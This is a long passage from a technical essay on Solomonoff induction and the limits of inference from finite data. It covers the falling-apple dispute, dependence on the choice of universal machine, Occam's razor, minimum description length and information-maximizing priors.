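The guarantee also depends on using the exact mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose average log loss is almost as low as the mixture's. Suppose the true law's output begins with a string to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^−30, about one in a billion. A flawed predictor matches the mixture except after this string, where it gives even odds for each of the next million bits. Its average loss is less than a thousandth of a bit higher, because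 the string is so improbable under the mixture. But under the true law the string is certain to appear, and the predictor then does no better than chance on the next million bits.

Li and Teng proved that the worst-case damage from a fixed average flaw can grow in proportion to 2^K. The damage stays about as small as the flaw when averaged over processes according to their prior weights. They suggest this helps explain why language models with excellent average scores can still fail badly in rare situations. Unlimited compute would remove such errors.

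### Errors that no computer can avoid

Other errors remain even with unlimited computing power. If the law prints the results of k fair coin flips and then 0s forever, there are 2^k possible laws, all equally likely, so the no-free-lunch result applies to the first k steps. Every predictor averages k/2 wrong guesses on those steps, whatever its prior.

As in the oatmeal example, every predictor that makes definite guesses is wrong at all k steps under one of the laws, which is twice the average number of errors. Most of these laws have a complexity of about k bits, since only a small fraction of strings have much shorter programs. Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1,000 errors on such a law, and no learner could average fewer than 500. Hutter concludes that for most processes, errors in proportion to K are unavoidable.

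A complex law need not be hard to predict for long, however. Hutter imagines a sequence in which every observation is the same picture, and the picture takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows about a million errors, but after one picture the learner already expects the next to be the same. Hutter's bound on future errors captures this. After n observations, the expected total of future errors (measured by a relative of squared error) is at most

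[K(μ | x) + K(n)] · ln 2

up to a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for the process when the machine can also read the observations x. Once the picture is among the observations, "the same again" is a very short program. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) has an even simpler case, a predictor that learns any sequence that ends in 0s for ever, however complex its beginning. In both cases the complex part of the law has to arrive as data first, and the learner gets it no faster than the observations come in.

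Finite data also limits how often a learner can name the true law. An n-bit record can take 2^n forms, so any method that assigns a law to each record can name at most 2^n laws. If the truth is equally likely to be any of 2^k laws, the method names the right one with probability at most 2^(n−k). With 1,000 bits of data and k = 1,020, that limit is about one in a million.

### When the truth is longer than the data

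Many real processes are probably far more complex than any record of them. Suppose a million bits of weather data come from a process whose shortest program has a billion bits. The convergence theorem is then consistent with an error at every step, so it guarantees nothing about these data.

The regret bound still helps, because it applies to every hypothesis, not only the true one. Suppose a rough 200-bit rule that predicts tomorrow's weather from today's loses an average of 0.6 bits per observation, or 600,000 bits over a million observations. The mixture's total loss is then at most 600,200 bits, compared with a million bits for giving even odds every day. Hutter shows that the same reasoning covers processes that no program can compute. The mixture predicts them almost as well as any simple computable predictor.

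The true process hardly contributes to these predictions. Its program is almost a billion bits longer than the rough rule. Since its loss cannot be less than zero, it can offset at most 600,000 of those bits over a million observations, which leaves a deficit of more than 999 million. Programs of intermediate length add a little detail to the rough rule. One that is 50 bits longer than the rule gets more weight than the rule once it has saved more than 50 bits of loss. The amount of detail in the learner's predictions therefore depends on how much the data have supported so far, and faster computing does not change it.

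### Physics from a falling apple

People disagree about how little data would be enough to discover the laws of physics. *That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a world with many scientists as capable as Einstein, where the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The message stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. The bits form a grid, and after years of work, one of the two leading theories is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and supports this theory over its rival. From the third, the scientists infer how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth, they can predict almost everything they see.

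Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of their evidence. A superintelligent Bayesian with a webcam, he writes, would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics. He accepts that each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but he thinks this limit allows far more inference than the scientists in his story achieve.

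titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, disputed the claim in a 2023 post. titotal takes it to mean that the learner would consider Newton's law of gravity highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of some grass. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, agrees with titotal and adds that any data allow only a "maximum inference". If someone has three siblings and tells you that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third.

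*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* mainly argues that, even if three frames were enough in principle, no actual system could get from them to a theory of gravity without a long series of intermediate steps. The post compares this to finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities, where an exhaustive search would succeed but take far too long, as with Shannon's chess program. This is a good objection to stories about real machines, but it doesn't apply to a learner with unlimited compute. One commenter reads the apple passage as describing a theoretical ideal, what Solomonoff induction might achieve on a hypercomputer. For that learner, only the amount of data matters, and we can calculate it.

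An ordinary webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames have about 22 million. Nobody in the dispute says how many bits the laws of physics would take, but titotal agrees that they are not complicated to write down. A generous estimate of 10,000 bits would be less than a two-thousandth of the video. The amount of raw data is therefore not an obstacle, and Yudkowsky is right to that extent.

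But most of those bits describe the apple's skin and the background. In a picture with 480 rows, the apple's height takes about nine bits per frame. A path with constant acceleration has three adjustable numbers (the starting height, the starting speed and the acceleration), so it can fit any three heights exactly. The fourth frame is the first that could test it, and predicting the height there correctly would save at most about nine bits. Details such as the apple's outline would add a little more. The gain from each further frame then shrinks quickly, and titotal asks what frame 21 could reveal that the first 20 had not.

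The rival explanations are a bigger problem. titotal lists several: the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. All of these predict the same pixels as Newton's law, so the video cannot change their relative weights. In principle, the pull between two falling apples could distinguish these explanations. But two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, which is a millionth of a pixel if a pixel covers a millimetre. A gentle breeze pushes the apples billions of times harder than their gravity pulls them together.

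General relativity is even harder to distinguish from Newton's theory. One of its classic tests was whether the sun bends starlight that grazes it by 1.75 arcseconds. That angle is about 1/190 of a pixel for a webcam with a 60-degree view, and an apple bends light vastly less than the sun does.

The choice between these explanations therefore depends on the prior. titotal says Occam's razor counts heavily against Newton's law here, because it needs an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture and about 7 orders of magnitude farther away. But Solomonoff induction penalises the length of a description, not the size of what it describes. In the self-delimiting code from the first section, the exponents 25 and 7 take 12 and 8 bits, which together reduce the explanation's weight by a factor of about a million, not 10^25.

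The rest of the law takes more bits to specify. If Newton's account is 100 bits longer than "things accelerate downwards", it has about 10^−30 of the simpler account's weight, so the claim about the apple fails on titotal's reading. The claim is trivially true on the weakest reading, because the mixture gives general relativity a small positive weight before the first frame arrives.

Yudkowsky has a better argument, which the comparison of laws of motion leaves out. He imagines a learner that simulates every possible universe with simple physics and looks for those in which the observations occur. One set of physical laws might account for the apple's skin, the grass and the light as well as the fall. If a program that simulated those laws were shorter than a separate description of everything in the picture, the true laws would gain weight from millions of pixels that have nothing to do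 with falling. But the program would also have to specify where and when in its universe the camera is, and how all the chance events that shaped this apple turned out. Nobody in the dispute estimates how many bits this would take.

titotal's own pictures are a test case. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both the apple and the grass are computer-generated, and that the software which drew them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A program that only draws the scene is thus one more rival. Yudkowsky could answer that the people who made the pictures live in a universe with general relativity, so a simulation of that universe would produce them too. The disagreement comes down to whether the shortest program for a few frames simulates a universe or just draws a picture.

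## Whether simplicity is what makes the predictor work

The dispute about the falling apple depended on which program is shortest, so it matters whether short programs deserve extra weight. Rathmanner and Hutter think they do. They hold that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in the same sense that classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning, and that Occam's razor is part of the solution. They argue that every scientist relies on a bias towards simplicity, and that Solomonoff induction needs to assume only that the world has some structure, not a particular kind.

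Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reduces the argument for Occam's razor to two steps. First, Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity, in that they favor continuations that make the whole record more compressible. Second, they are reliable, because their predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process produces the data. A preference for simplicity would therefore lead to the truth. Critics ask what "simple" means here, and whether simplicity in that sense has anything to do with the predictors' reliability.

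### An exception with a one-bit program

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The standard defence is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U, so c is the interpreter's length. The same interpreter works for every x, so c does not grow with the data. The same reasoning applies to mixtures, so on any sequence the learner that uses U loses at most c bits more in total than the learner that uses V.

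But c can be large enough to reverse a prediction. In the example of 40 alternating bits, the law had a 15-bit program, and a rival that prints 40 alternating bits and then 1s for ever had a 30-bit program. Suppose we build a new machine that prints the rival's sequence if its input begins with a 1, and runs the rest of the input on the old machine if it begins with a 0. The new machine is universal, because it can run every old program with one extra bit. The rival now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, while the law has a 16-bit program and a weight of 2^−16. The odds were 32,768 to 1 for the law on the old machine, and are now 32,768 to 1 for the rival. If we count only these programs, the learner gives a 99.997% probability that bit 41 will be a 1.

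If bit 41 is a 0, the rival is eliminated and every surviving program has exactly half the weight it had on the old machine, so the two machines give the same predictions from then on. Their total losses are also nearly equal, but the invariance theorem limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. On the old machine, the learner loses about 15 bits over the first 40 observations and almost nothing on the next, while on the new machine it loses about one bit over the first 40 and 15 bits on the next.

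Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we choose two machines first and then let the record grow, the difference between the record's complexity on one machine and on the other, divided by the record's length, shrinks to zero. But if the record comes first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

### Machines that delay learning

A constant of 1,000 bits is negligible for a record of a billion bits, but a bound with that constant guarantees nothing for a record of 500 bits, because a learner that gives even odds at every step loses only 500 bits.

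Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, built universal machines that exploit this gap. With a small change, one of their constructions also works for pure prediction. The machine treats the first m bits of its input as a mask and runs the rest on an ordinary machine. Wherever the mask has a 1, it flips the corresponding bit of the output. If the input is random, the mask is m fair coin flips, so the first m bits of output are also fair coin flips, whatever the ordinary machine prints.

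A learner that uses this masking machine gives even odds on each of the first m observations. It then predicts the next one as if it had never seen them, because the unknown mask hides all the information they carried about the program. If m is a million, the learner gains nothing from its first million observations, even if they are all 1s. Yet the machine is universal, the learner gives shorter programs more weight, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem still applies. Leike and Hutter note that when the shortest program is longer than m bits, Solomonoff induction is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors.

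Their main results concern AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent, which predicts with a mixture of this kind and chooses its actions to maximise expected reward. A bad prior can harm such an agent permanently. Suppose the agent is about 99% sure that the world will behave normally while it follows a certain rule, but will never reward it again once it breaks the rule. While the agent obeys, this world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it observes weakens that belief. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent expects at most about 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. The rule might require it to guess bits by a method that is right a third of the time, even though coin flips would be right half the time.

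Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version of the proof, in which every possible world has a copy that differs only in that disobedience is punished, and the prior gives the copies much more weight.

A pure predictor is safer because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. In the 40-bit example, bit 41 tests the exception even though the learner believed in it. AIXI may never test its belief in punishment, because it would have to break the rule to do so. Leike and Hutter add that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about its next reward, since the threat of later punishment then can't deter it.

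### The search for a natural machine

Which of two programs is shorter depends on the language they are written in, which complicates the reply that nobody would choose such strange machines. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth compares two Python programs. Printing zeros forever takes two lines, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes six. A language with different basic operations could make the second program the shorter one.

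Neth connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and we have already observed it, or if it is blue and we have not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler only because our language treats it as a basic term.

Leike and Hutter consider accepting a machine only if it and some reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other. This requirement excludes the masking machine when m is large, because that machine needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program, but it does not exclude every dogmatic prior. A machine that produces the 99% prior above needs only seven extra bits, and the interpreter in the other direction can be short if the rule is simple. Someone would also have to choose the reference machine.

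In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid having to choose a universal machine. He imagined universal machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that would stay the same as this continued, but no such distribution exists. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw, but later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of the learner's prior information.

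Rathmanner and Hutter suggest including such information by giving the machine the learner's background knowledge as extra input when measuring complexity. This can shorten the programs of hypotheses that the knowledge helps describe, but it does not by itself lengthen the one-bit program for the exception.

A better reply is that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. For any two machines, each one's mixture gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the other's. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that two learners with different machines will almost surely come to agree, in the sense that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero.

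The predictions converge only "almost surely", and Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of these predictors there are sequences on which they never do. The theorem also concerns the long run. Neth objects that after any finite number of green emeralds, it gives us no reason to expect the next one to be green rather than grue.

### The same predictors without short programs

Sterkenburg has another objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. It rests on a theorem about the two forms of the predictor from the first section: a universal machine fed with fair coin flips, and a weighted average of hypotheses. The weights must be positive and add up to at most 1, and a program must be able to approximate them from below, but they need not depend on length.

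Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that, across all machines and all such weights, the two forms produce exactly the same set of predictors. For any choice of weights, some universal machine gives the same predictions when its input is coin flips, and every universal machine corresponds to some choice of weights. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing a prior. Sterkenburg calls this result a representation theorem because it describes one set of predictors in two ways.

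The coin does not have to be fair. A more general version, which Sterkenburg sets out in the 2026 chapter, allows any computable source of random input that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the input has a 35% chance of beginning with the ten-bit program 1111111111 and only a 10% chance of beginning with the one-bit program 0. The longer program has more weight, but the full range of suitable universal machines still produces the same set of predictors. The same predictor can therefore be described with or without weights that depend on program length.

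We could restore the link by defining a program's complexity as −log2 of its prior probability. The ten-bit program would then have a complexity of 1.5 bits and the one-bit program 3.3 bits. But every prior favours the programs that are simple by its own measure, so "simple" would only mean "probable in advance".

Sterkenburg concludes that reliability comes from dominance, which requires only that each hypothesis have some positive weight. The proof does not use the length of a hypothesis's program. Sterkenburg restates the argument for Occam's razor as the claim that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable if the source is computable, and notes that this conclusion only returns what the argument assumed.

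The masking machine supports this criticism. A learner that uses it prefers short programs and has the full convergence guarantee, yet it can do no better than chance for a million observations. Preferring programs that are short on some universal machine is therefore not enough for fast learning.

A defender of the razor can reply that the weights of infinitely many hypotheses must still decline. The link between probabilities and code lengths makes this reply stronger. Suppose a program of k bits computes the weights. Anyone who has it can construct a code in which hypothesis i has a codeword of about log2(1/w_i) bits. The program and the codeword together identify the hypothesis, so, up to a constant,

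K(i) ≤ log2(1/w_i) + k

A prior with a short description cannot give much weight to any particular complicated hypothesis. If the shortest program for the prior is k bits long, and the shortest program for hypothesis i is K(i) bits long, then the hypothesis's weight w_i can exceed 2^−K(i) by a factor of at most about 2^k. For example, a prior that puts 99% of its weight on one memorising program containing a million patternless bits would itself take about a million bits to describe, because the description has to specify the memorising program.

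However, a prior with a short description can still give very little weight to simple hypotheses. Describing the masking machine takes little more than an ordinary machine and the number m, but the masking machine gives every deterministic law a weight of at most 2^−m. The reply also assumes we should prefer priors with short descriptions. That is another preference for simplicity, and which descriptions are short again depends on the machine.

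Sterkenburg is therefore right that simplicity does not explain why the predictor succeeds in the limit. But a learner with finite data never reaches that limit. Its predictions after n bits depend on the actual weights, so a preference for simplicity can make them much better or worse, depending on the machine.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's argument, used in the first section to show that no program can compute the ideal predictions, applies to any method of prediction. Putnam wanted an inductive method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. No method can do both, because for any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by always writing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability, or a 0 if the two are tied.

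Laplace's rule, which gave the odds of a sunrise, is an easy example. After n bits, of which h were 1s, it gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1. The first prediction is 1/2, a tie, so we write 0. The second is 1/3, so we write 1. The third is 2/4, another tie, so we write 0, and the fourth is 2/5, so we write 1. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore 01 repeated forever.

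Solomonoff induction detects every computable pattern, but it is not computable. Sterkenburg shows that a predictor still can't detect every computable pattern if we require only that a program can approximate its probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall. To construct a computable sequence that such a predictor fails to learn, we write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rises above one half, then write a 0 and start again. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must always reach that threshold, because an endless run of 1s is a computable continuation. The sequence therefore contains infinitely many 0s, each at a point where the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half.

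A learner with a more powerful computer faces the same problem. The unbounded learner, which has a machine that can tell whether any program halts, learns every sequence that an ordinary program can produce. But a program with access to the same machine could work out the learner's predictions and always write the bit the learner gave the lower probability, producing a sequence the learner would never learn. Sterkenburg notes that the argument repeats at every higher level of computability.

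Rathmanner and Hutter respond to incomputability by treating the theory as a "gold standard". They compare it to quantum electrodynamics, which in principle covers all of chemistry but is usually too hard to calculate with, so chemists use approximations. They also use the example of the Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, although human solvers usually need more.

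These standards let us rank attempts, since a 25-move solution is closer to the ideal than a 40-move one. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff induction gives no such guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine.

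### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the replies to machine dependence and incomputability undermine each other. Defenders answer the first objection by saying that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run, and the second by saying that we can use computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge.

By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then no longer guarantees that they will come to agree. Neth gives a simple example in which one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip and another is certain that every bit will be a 0. However many 0s they both see, the first still gives a probability of zero to the claim that all future bits will be 0s, and the second gives it a probability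 of one.

We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. They would then agree in the long run, but they would all exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for calculating, and that the learner's real beliefs are the exact mixture. Neth doubts that any physical system could hold such beliefs, since it can apparently represent and act on only a computable prior. This is a serious problem for the theory as a guide to building machines. The unbounded learner avoids it because it has the exact mixture, but its predictions from a short record still depend on its choice of universal machine.

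### Which claims about simplicity survive

The argument for Occam's razor combines three claims that need different support. The first is that the world is simple. Rathmanner and Hutter call it "massively structured", but the theory does not prove this. The convergence theorem assumes only that a computable process produces the data, and such a process can be arbitrarily complex. Sterkenburg sees little reason to think nature must be computable, and finds computability more plausible as a limit on the methods people can use. On that view, the regret bound means that the mixture does almost as well as any method we could run that has a short program.

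Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, tested directly whether simpler patterns are more common among the outputs of a simple computing device, World Bank time series, RNA structures and polynomial curves. They drew pairs of patterns and guessed that the more compressible one was more probable. When they drew patterns in proportion to how often they occur, the guess was right 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. When they drew all patterns with equal probability, it was right 63% to 80% of the time.

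Many of the failures involve simple patterns that are rare. In the time series, a 1 stood for a value above the average and a 0 for one below it. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times more probable than a row of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although the two were equally compressible. Steady growth produces the first pattern, while the second requires one very low value among high ones. Alaskandarani and Dingle conclude that the argument for preferring simpler hypotheses is "somewhat weakened". Their results support the claim that the world is simple only as a moderate tendency in the systems they examined, with simplicity measured by a particular compression method.

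The second claim, that simple hypotheses deserve more weight, follows if we choose a machine and treat all its inputs as equally likely, but the convergence guarantee does not justify either step.

The third claim, that some declining weighting is unavoidable, holds despite all these objections because it requires only infinitely many hypotheses and a finite total weight. But it doesn't determine how to rank any finite set of hypotheses. Two learners with unlimited compute can see the same 40 alternating bits and make opposite predictions for bit 41, each with 99.997% confidence, because they use different universal machines. More computation won't make them agree, but observing bit 41 will.

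## How fine a distinction finite data can support

One more bit was enough to decide between the two hypotheses about the alternating sequence because they predicted opposite values for it. Most rival hypotheses make much more similar predictions. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and the hypothesis that it lands heads 51% of the time assign almost the same probability to every flip, so it takes thousands of flips to tell them apart. The number of observations therefore limits how finely a learner can distinguish hypotheses, however much it computes.

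### The resolution of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads. After n flips, the natural estimate of θ is the fraction of heads. The typical distance between this estimate and θ, called the standard error, is √(θ(1−θ)/n), or about 1/(2√n) for a coin near 1/2. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals two of these standard errors wide, each has width 1/√n, so there are √n intervals. Specifying which one contains θ takes log2 √n = ½ log2 n bits.

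| Flips | Standard error near 1/2 | Distinguishable values | Bits of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

The learner needs four times as many flips in total to estimate the coin's bias to one more binary digit, and a hundred times as many for one more decimal digit.

Unlimited compute would not give a learner more information about a coin's bias from the same flips. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, every sequence with h heads and t tails has the same probability, θ^h (1−θ)^t, so the order of the flips adds no information about θ beyond the counts.

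Measured by log loss, the evidence builds up slowly. If a coin's true bias is 0.51, predicting with 0.51 instead of 0.50 reduces the loss by an average of 0.00029 bits per flip. After 100 flips the average gain is 0.03 bits, which changes the odds by 2%. After 10,000 flips it is 2.9 bits, which multiplies the odds by about 7, and after a million it is 289 bits.

### What an extra parameter costs

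In a two-part code, this resolution determines how many bits it takes to state each adjustable number in a model. The code first states a hypothesis, then the data encoded using that hypothesis. The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis that makes the total shortest. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald explains how precisely such a code should state its parameters.

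For the coin, the first part states a bias, and the second part takes as many bits as the log loss of that bias on the flips. If the stated bias differs from the best-fitting one by δ, the second part grows by about

2nδ² / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 nδ² bits

for a coin near 1/2. Suppose the code allows only biases on a grid with spacing d. Naming one of them takes log2(1/d) bits, and the nearest is off by at most d/2. With a spacing of 1/√n, the first part takes ½ log2 n bits, and rounding adds at most 0.7 bits to the second.

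For a million flips, this grid has 1,000 values, so naming one takes 10 bits. A grid ten times finer would add 3.3 bits to the name and shorten the encoding of the data by less than one bit. If the grid were ten times coarser, the name would be 3.3 bits shorter, but encoding the data could take 72 more bits. Grünwald first considers a code with a separate codeword for each possible count of heads, from 0 to n. Each codeword would take about 20 bits here, and half of them would specify digits that hardly affect the fit.

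With k parameters the total length is

−log2 P(data | best-fitting parameters) + (k/2) log2 n

plus a constant that depends on k but not on n. An extra parameter therefore pays for itself once it shortens the second part by more than about ½ log2 n bits.

Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time after a head and 49% of the time after a tail. A model with one parameter gives heads a probability of 50% on every flip, while a model with two can give a different probability after each result. The second parameter saves 0.00029 bits per flip in describing the data, but it takes extra bits to specify. After 100 flips it has saved 0.03 bits and takes 3.3 to specify, and after 10,000 it has saved 2.9 and takes 6.6. The simpler model is false, but it gives the shorter total description until roughly 25,000 flips. After a million flips, the second parameter has saved 289 bits and takes 10 to specify.

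A parameter with no real effect also improves the fit, because it can always match some of the noise. On average this saves about 0.7 bits, however large n is, so as n grows, specifying the parameter soon takes more bits than it saves.

### The prior that learns the most

The physicists Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) used a different argument to arrive at coarse models in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*. They asked which prior over a model's parameters would let an experimenter learn the most about those parameters. They measured this by mutual information, the average number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

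With a flat prior over all biases, a single coin flip provides only 0.28 bits of information about the bias, because most biases could easily have produced either result. The prior that maximizes this information puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. The flip then reveals which coin it is, which provides one bit, the most that any experiment with two outcomes can provide.

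Scoring each bias shows why the best prior puts weight only on separate points. A bias's score is the relative entropy between the distribution of results it would produce and the distribution the learner expects on average. If one bias scored higher than the rest, moving weight to it would raise the mutual information, so under the best prior every bias with any weight must have the highest score. For one flip, the score is 1 bit at biases of 0 and 1 and falls to zero at 1/2, because a fair coin produces exactly the distribution the learner expects. For any finite number of flips, the score is a smooth curve that reaches its maximum at only finitely many biases, so the best prior puts all its weight on those.

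*The Binomial Channel* (Favano, Baniasadi et al., 2026) gives the exact best priors for up to three flips and proves that the best prior is unique for every number of flips.

| Flips | Biases with any weight | Their weights | Information learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 15/34, 4/34, 15/34 | 1.09 bits |
| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 15/38, 8/38, 15/38 | 1.25 bits |

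For large n, the most information n flips can supply about a coin's bias approaches ½ log2(nπ/2e) bits. This is about 9.6 bits for a million flips, close to the 10 bits from counting intervals.

For any predictor, there is also some bias at which its expected regret relative to someone who knows the bias is at least this large. No learner can therefore guarantee an expected regret below about 9.6 bits over a million flips of an unknown coin, even with unlimited compute.

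The number of points in the prior also grows with more data. *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* (Abbott and Machta, 2017) uses methods from physics to derive that it grows as n^(2/3). A million flips would then give roughly 10,000 points, although the flips distinguish only about 1,000 values. Favano and colleagues proved that the number lies between the order of √(n log log n) and about n/2, which also allows other growth rates, including a conjectured n^(3/4). The prior's coarseness matters most when data are scarce. If Abbott and Machta are right, the gaps between points eventually become smaller than the standard error, and the prior then rounds the bias no more severely than the data do.

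### Two isotopes that look like one

Scarce data can also make the best prior favour models with fewer parameters. Mattingly and colleagues consider a radioactive sample with equal amounts of two isotopes, which decay at rates k1 and k2. The expected reading at time t is

½ (e^(−k1·t) + e^(−k2·t))

and an instrument measures it at two times, the second about 2.7 times as late as the first.

Suppose the measurements are at times 1 and 2.72. If both rates are 0.5, the expected readings are 0.607 and 0.257. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.6, the expected readings are 0.610 and 0.266. With typical measurement noise of 0.1, both differences are less than a tenth of the noise, so the two samples are practically indistinguishable.

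When the noise is very large, the best prior has only two points, one where both isotopes last forever and one where both have vanished before the first measurement. As the noise falls, points appear where k1 = k2 and the sample behaves like a single isotope. Others then appear where one isotope is stable or vanishes at once. Pairs of different, finite rates get weight only when the measurements are precise enough to separate them. Going from one measurable parameter to two takes about fifty times as many repetitions, "perhaps the difference between a week's data and a year's".

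Data can also provide more information about the parameters of a simpler model. With noise of 0.1, the data provide 2.05 bits if the model assumes both rates are equal. For the full model, they provide 1.87 bits with Jeffreys prior and 2.35 bits with the best prior. Jeffreys prior is a standard choice, intended to be neutral, that gives equal weight to equal volumes of parameter space, measured in standard errors. It does worse because it puts most of its weight where there are many pairs of rates that no measurement of this quality could distinguish.

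This problem can become extreme with more parameters. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) fitted decay models with up to 26 rates to the same 26 noisy readings. With 26 rates, Jeffreys prior pulled the average prediction more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit, and the experiment yielded less than one bit of information. Under the best prior, it yielded essentially the same amount of information with any number of rates above three. The failure came from counting unmeasurable combinations of the extra rates as different hypotheses. It was not overfitting, since the extra rates barely changed the predictions.

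A single simple model may not be enough, even when there are few parameters. For an enzyme reaction with eight rate constants, Abbott and Machta found that the best prior puts weight on at least five simplified models, none of which describes the reaction well by itself.

### A prior that depends on the plan

The best prior depends on how many observations the experimenter intends to make, which is strange if a prior is meant to express belief. Suppose three people see the same coin flip land heads and differ only in how many flips they had planned. The first had planned one, the second two and the third three, and each used the best prior for that number. The first is now certain that the coin always lands heads. The second gives tails on the next flip a probability of 1/17, or 6%, and the third gives it 2/19, or 11%.

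If the first person flips again after all and gets tails, both of the permitted biases have zero probability. Bayes' rule cannot produce a posterior, and the only remedy is to choose another prior. Abbott and Machta acknowledge that this conflicts with the statistician Dennis Lindley's slogan, "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior". They reply that Jeffreys prior already conflicts with it, because a new kind of experiment calls for a new prior. In their view, repeating an experiment a million times also makes it a different experiment, just as using a much more precise instrument would.

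Mattingly and colleagues also accept that their prior will very likely exclude the true value of the parameter. They don't consider this a flaw, because physicists often use theories that omit microscopic effects they know exist. This is a reasonable defence of the method for choosing a model for one experiment of known size. It doesn't help a learner whose observations keep arriving, because that learner has no final sample size for which to choose a prior.

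Grünwald describes a related danger in two-part codes. If the code for hypotheses can change freely with n, the number of bits of data, someone could choose a code for each n that gives short names to rules that each reproduce one n-bit record. The shortest description would then always fit the data perfectly, and the method would overfit no matter how much data it had. Using the same code for all n avoids this. Solomonoff induction also avoids it, because its weights are fixed before the first observation.

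### Averaging over fine hypotheses

Solomonoff induction gives weight to every bias that a program can compute, including 0.5, 0.51 and 0.5137, without choosing a grid, a number of parameters or a set of points. No finite run of flips rules out any bias strictly between 0 and 1, because each such bias gives every possible result a nonzero probability.

Averaging over hypotheses also predicts better than choosing one. Grünwald shows that a mixture never takes more bits to encode the data than a two-part code with the same prior weights, and that it takes fewer whenever more than one hypothesis gives the data a positive probability, because the mixture adds up the contributions of all hypotheses while the two-part code uses only the largest. With 50 heads in 100 flips, for example, a two-part code that names one of the nine biases 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 takes 3.2 bits more than the best bias alone.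 An equal-weight mixture of the nine takes about 2.8 bits more, because 0.4 and 0.6 each contribute 13% as much as 0.5.

The learner's predictions are still coarse. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the odds between a heads probability of 0.50 and one of 0.51 differ from the prior odds by only 2%, so the learner's beliefs about the second decimal place have barely changed. It remains uncertain between such close values, and its forecast for the next flip averages over them.

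Digits of the bias beyond the tenth binary place also make little difference to the forecasts. Over a million flips of a coin with bias near 1/2, a predictor that uses the nearest of 1,000 evenly spaced biases loses in total less than one bit more than one that uses the exact best-fitting bias. By dominance, the mixture therefore loses at most about 10 bits more than the best-fitting bias for the digits, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest of the program.

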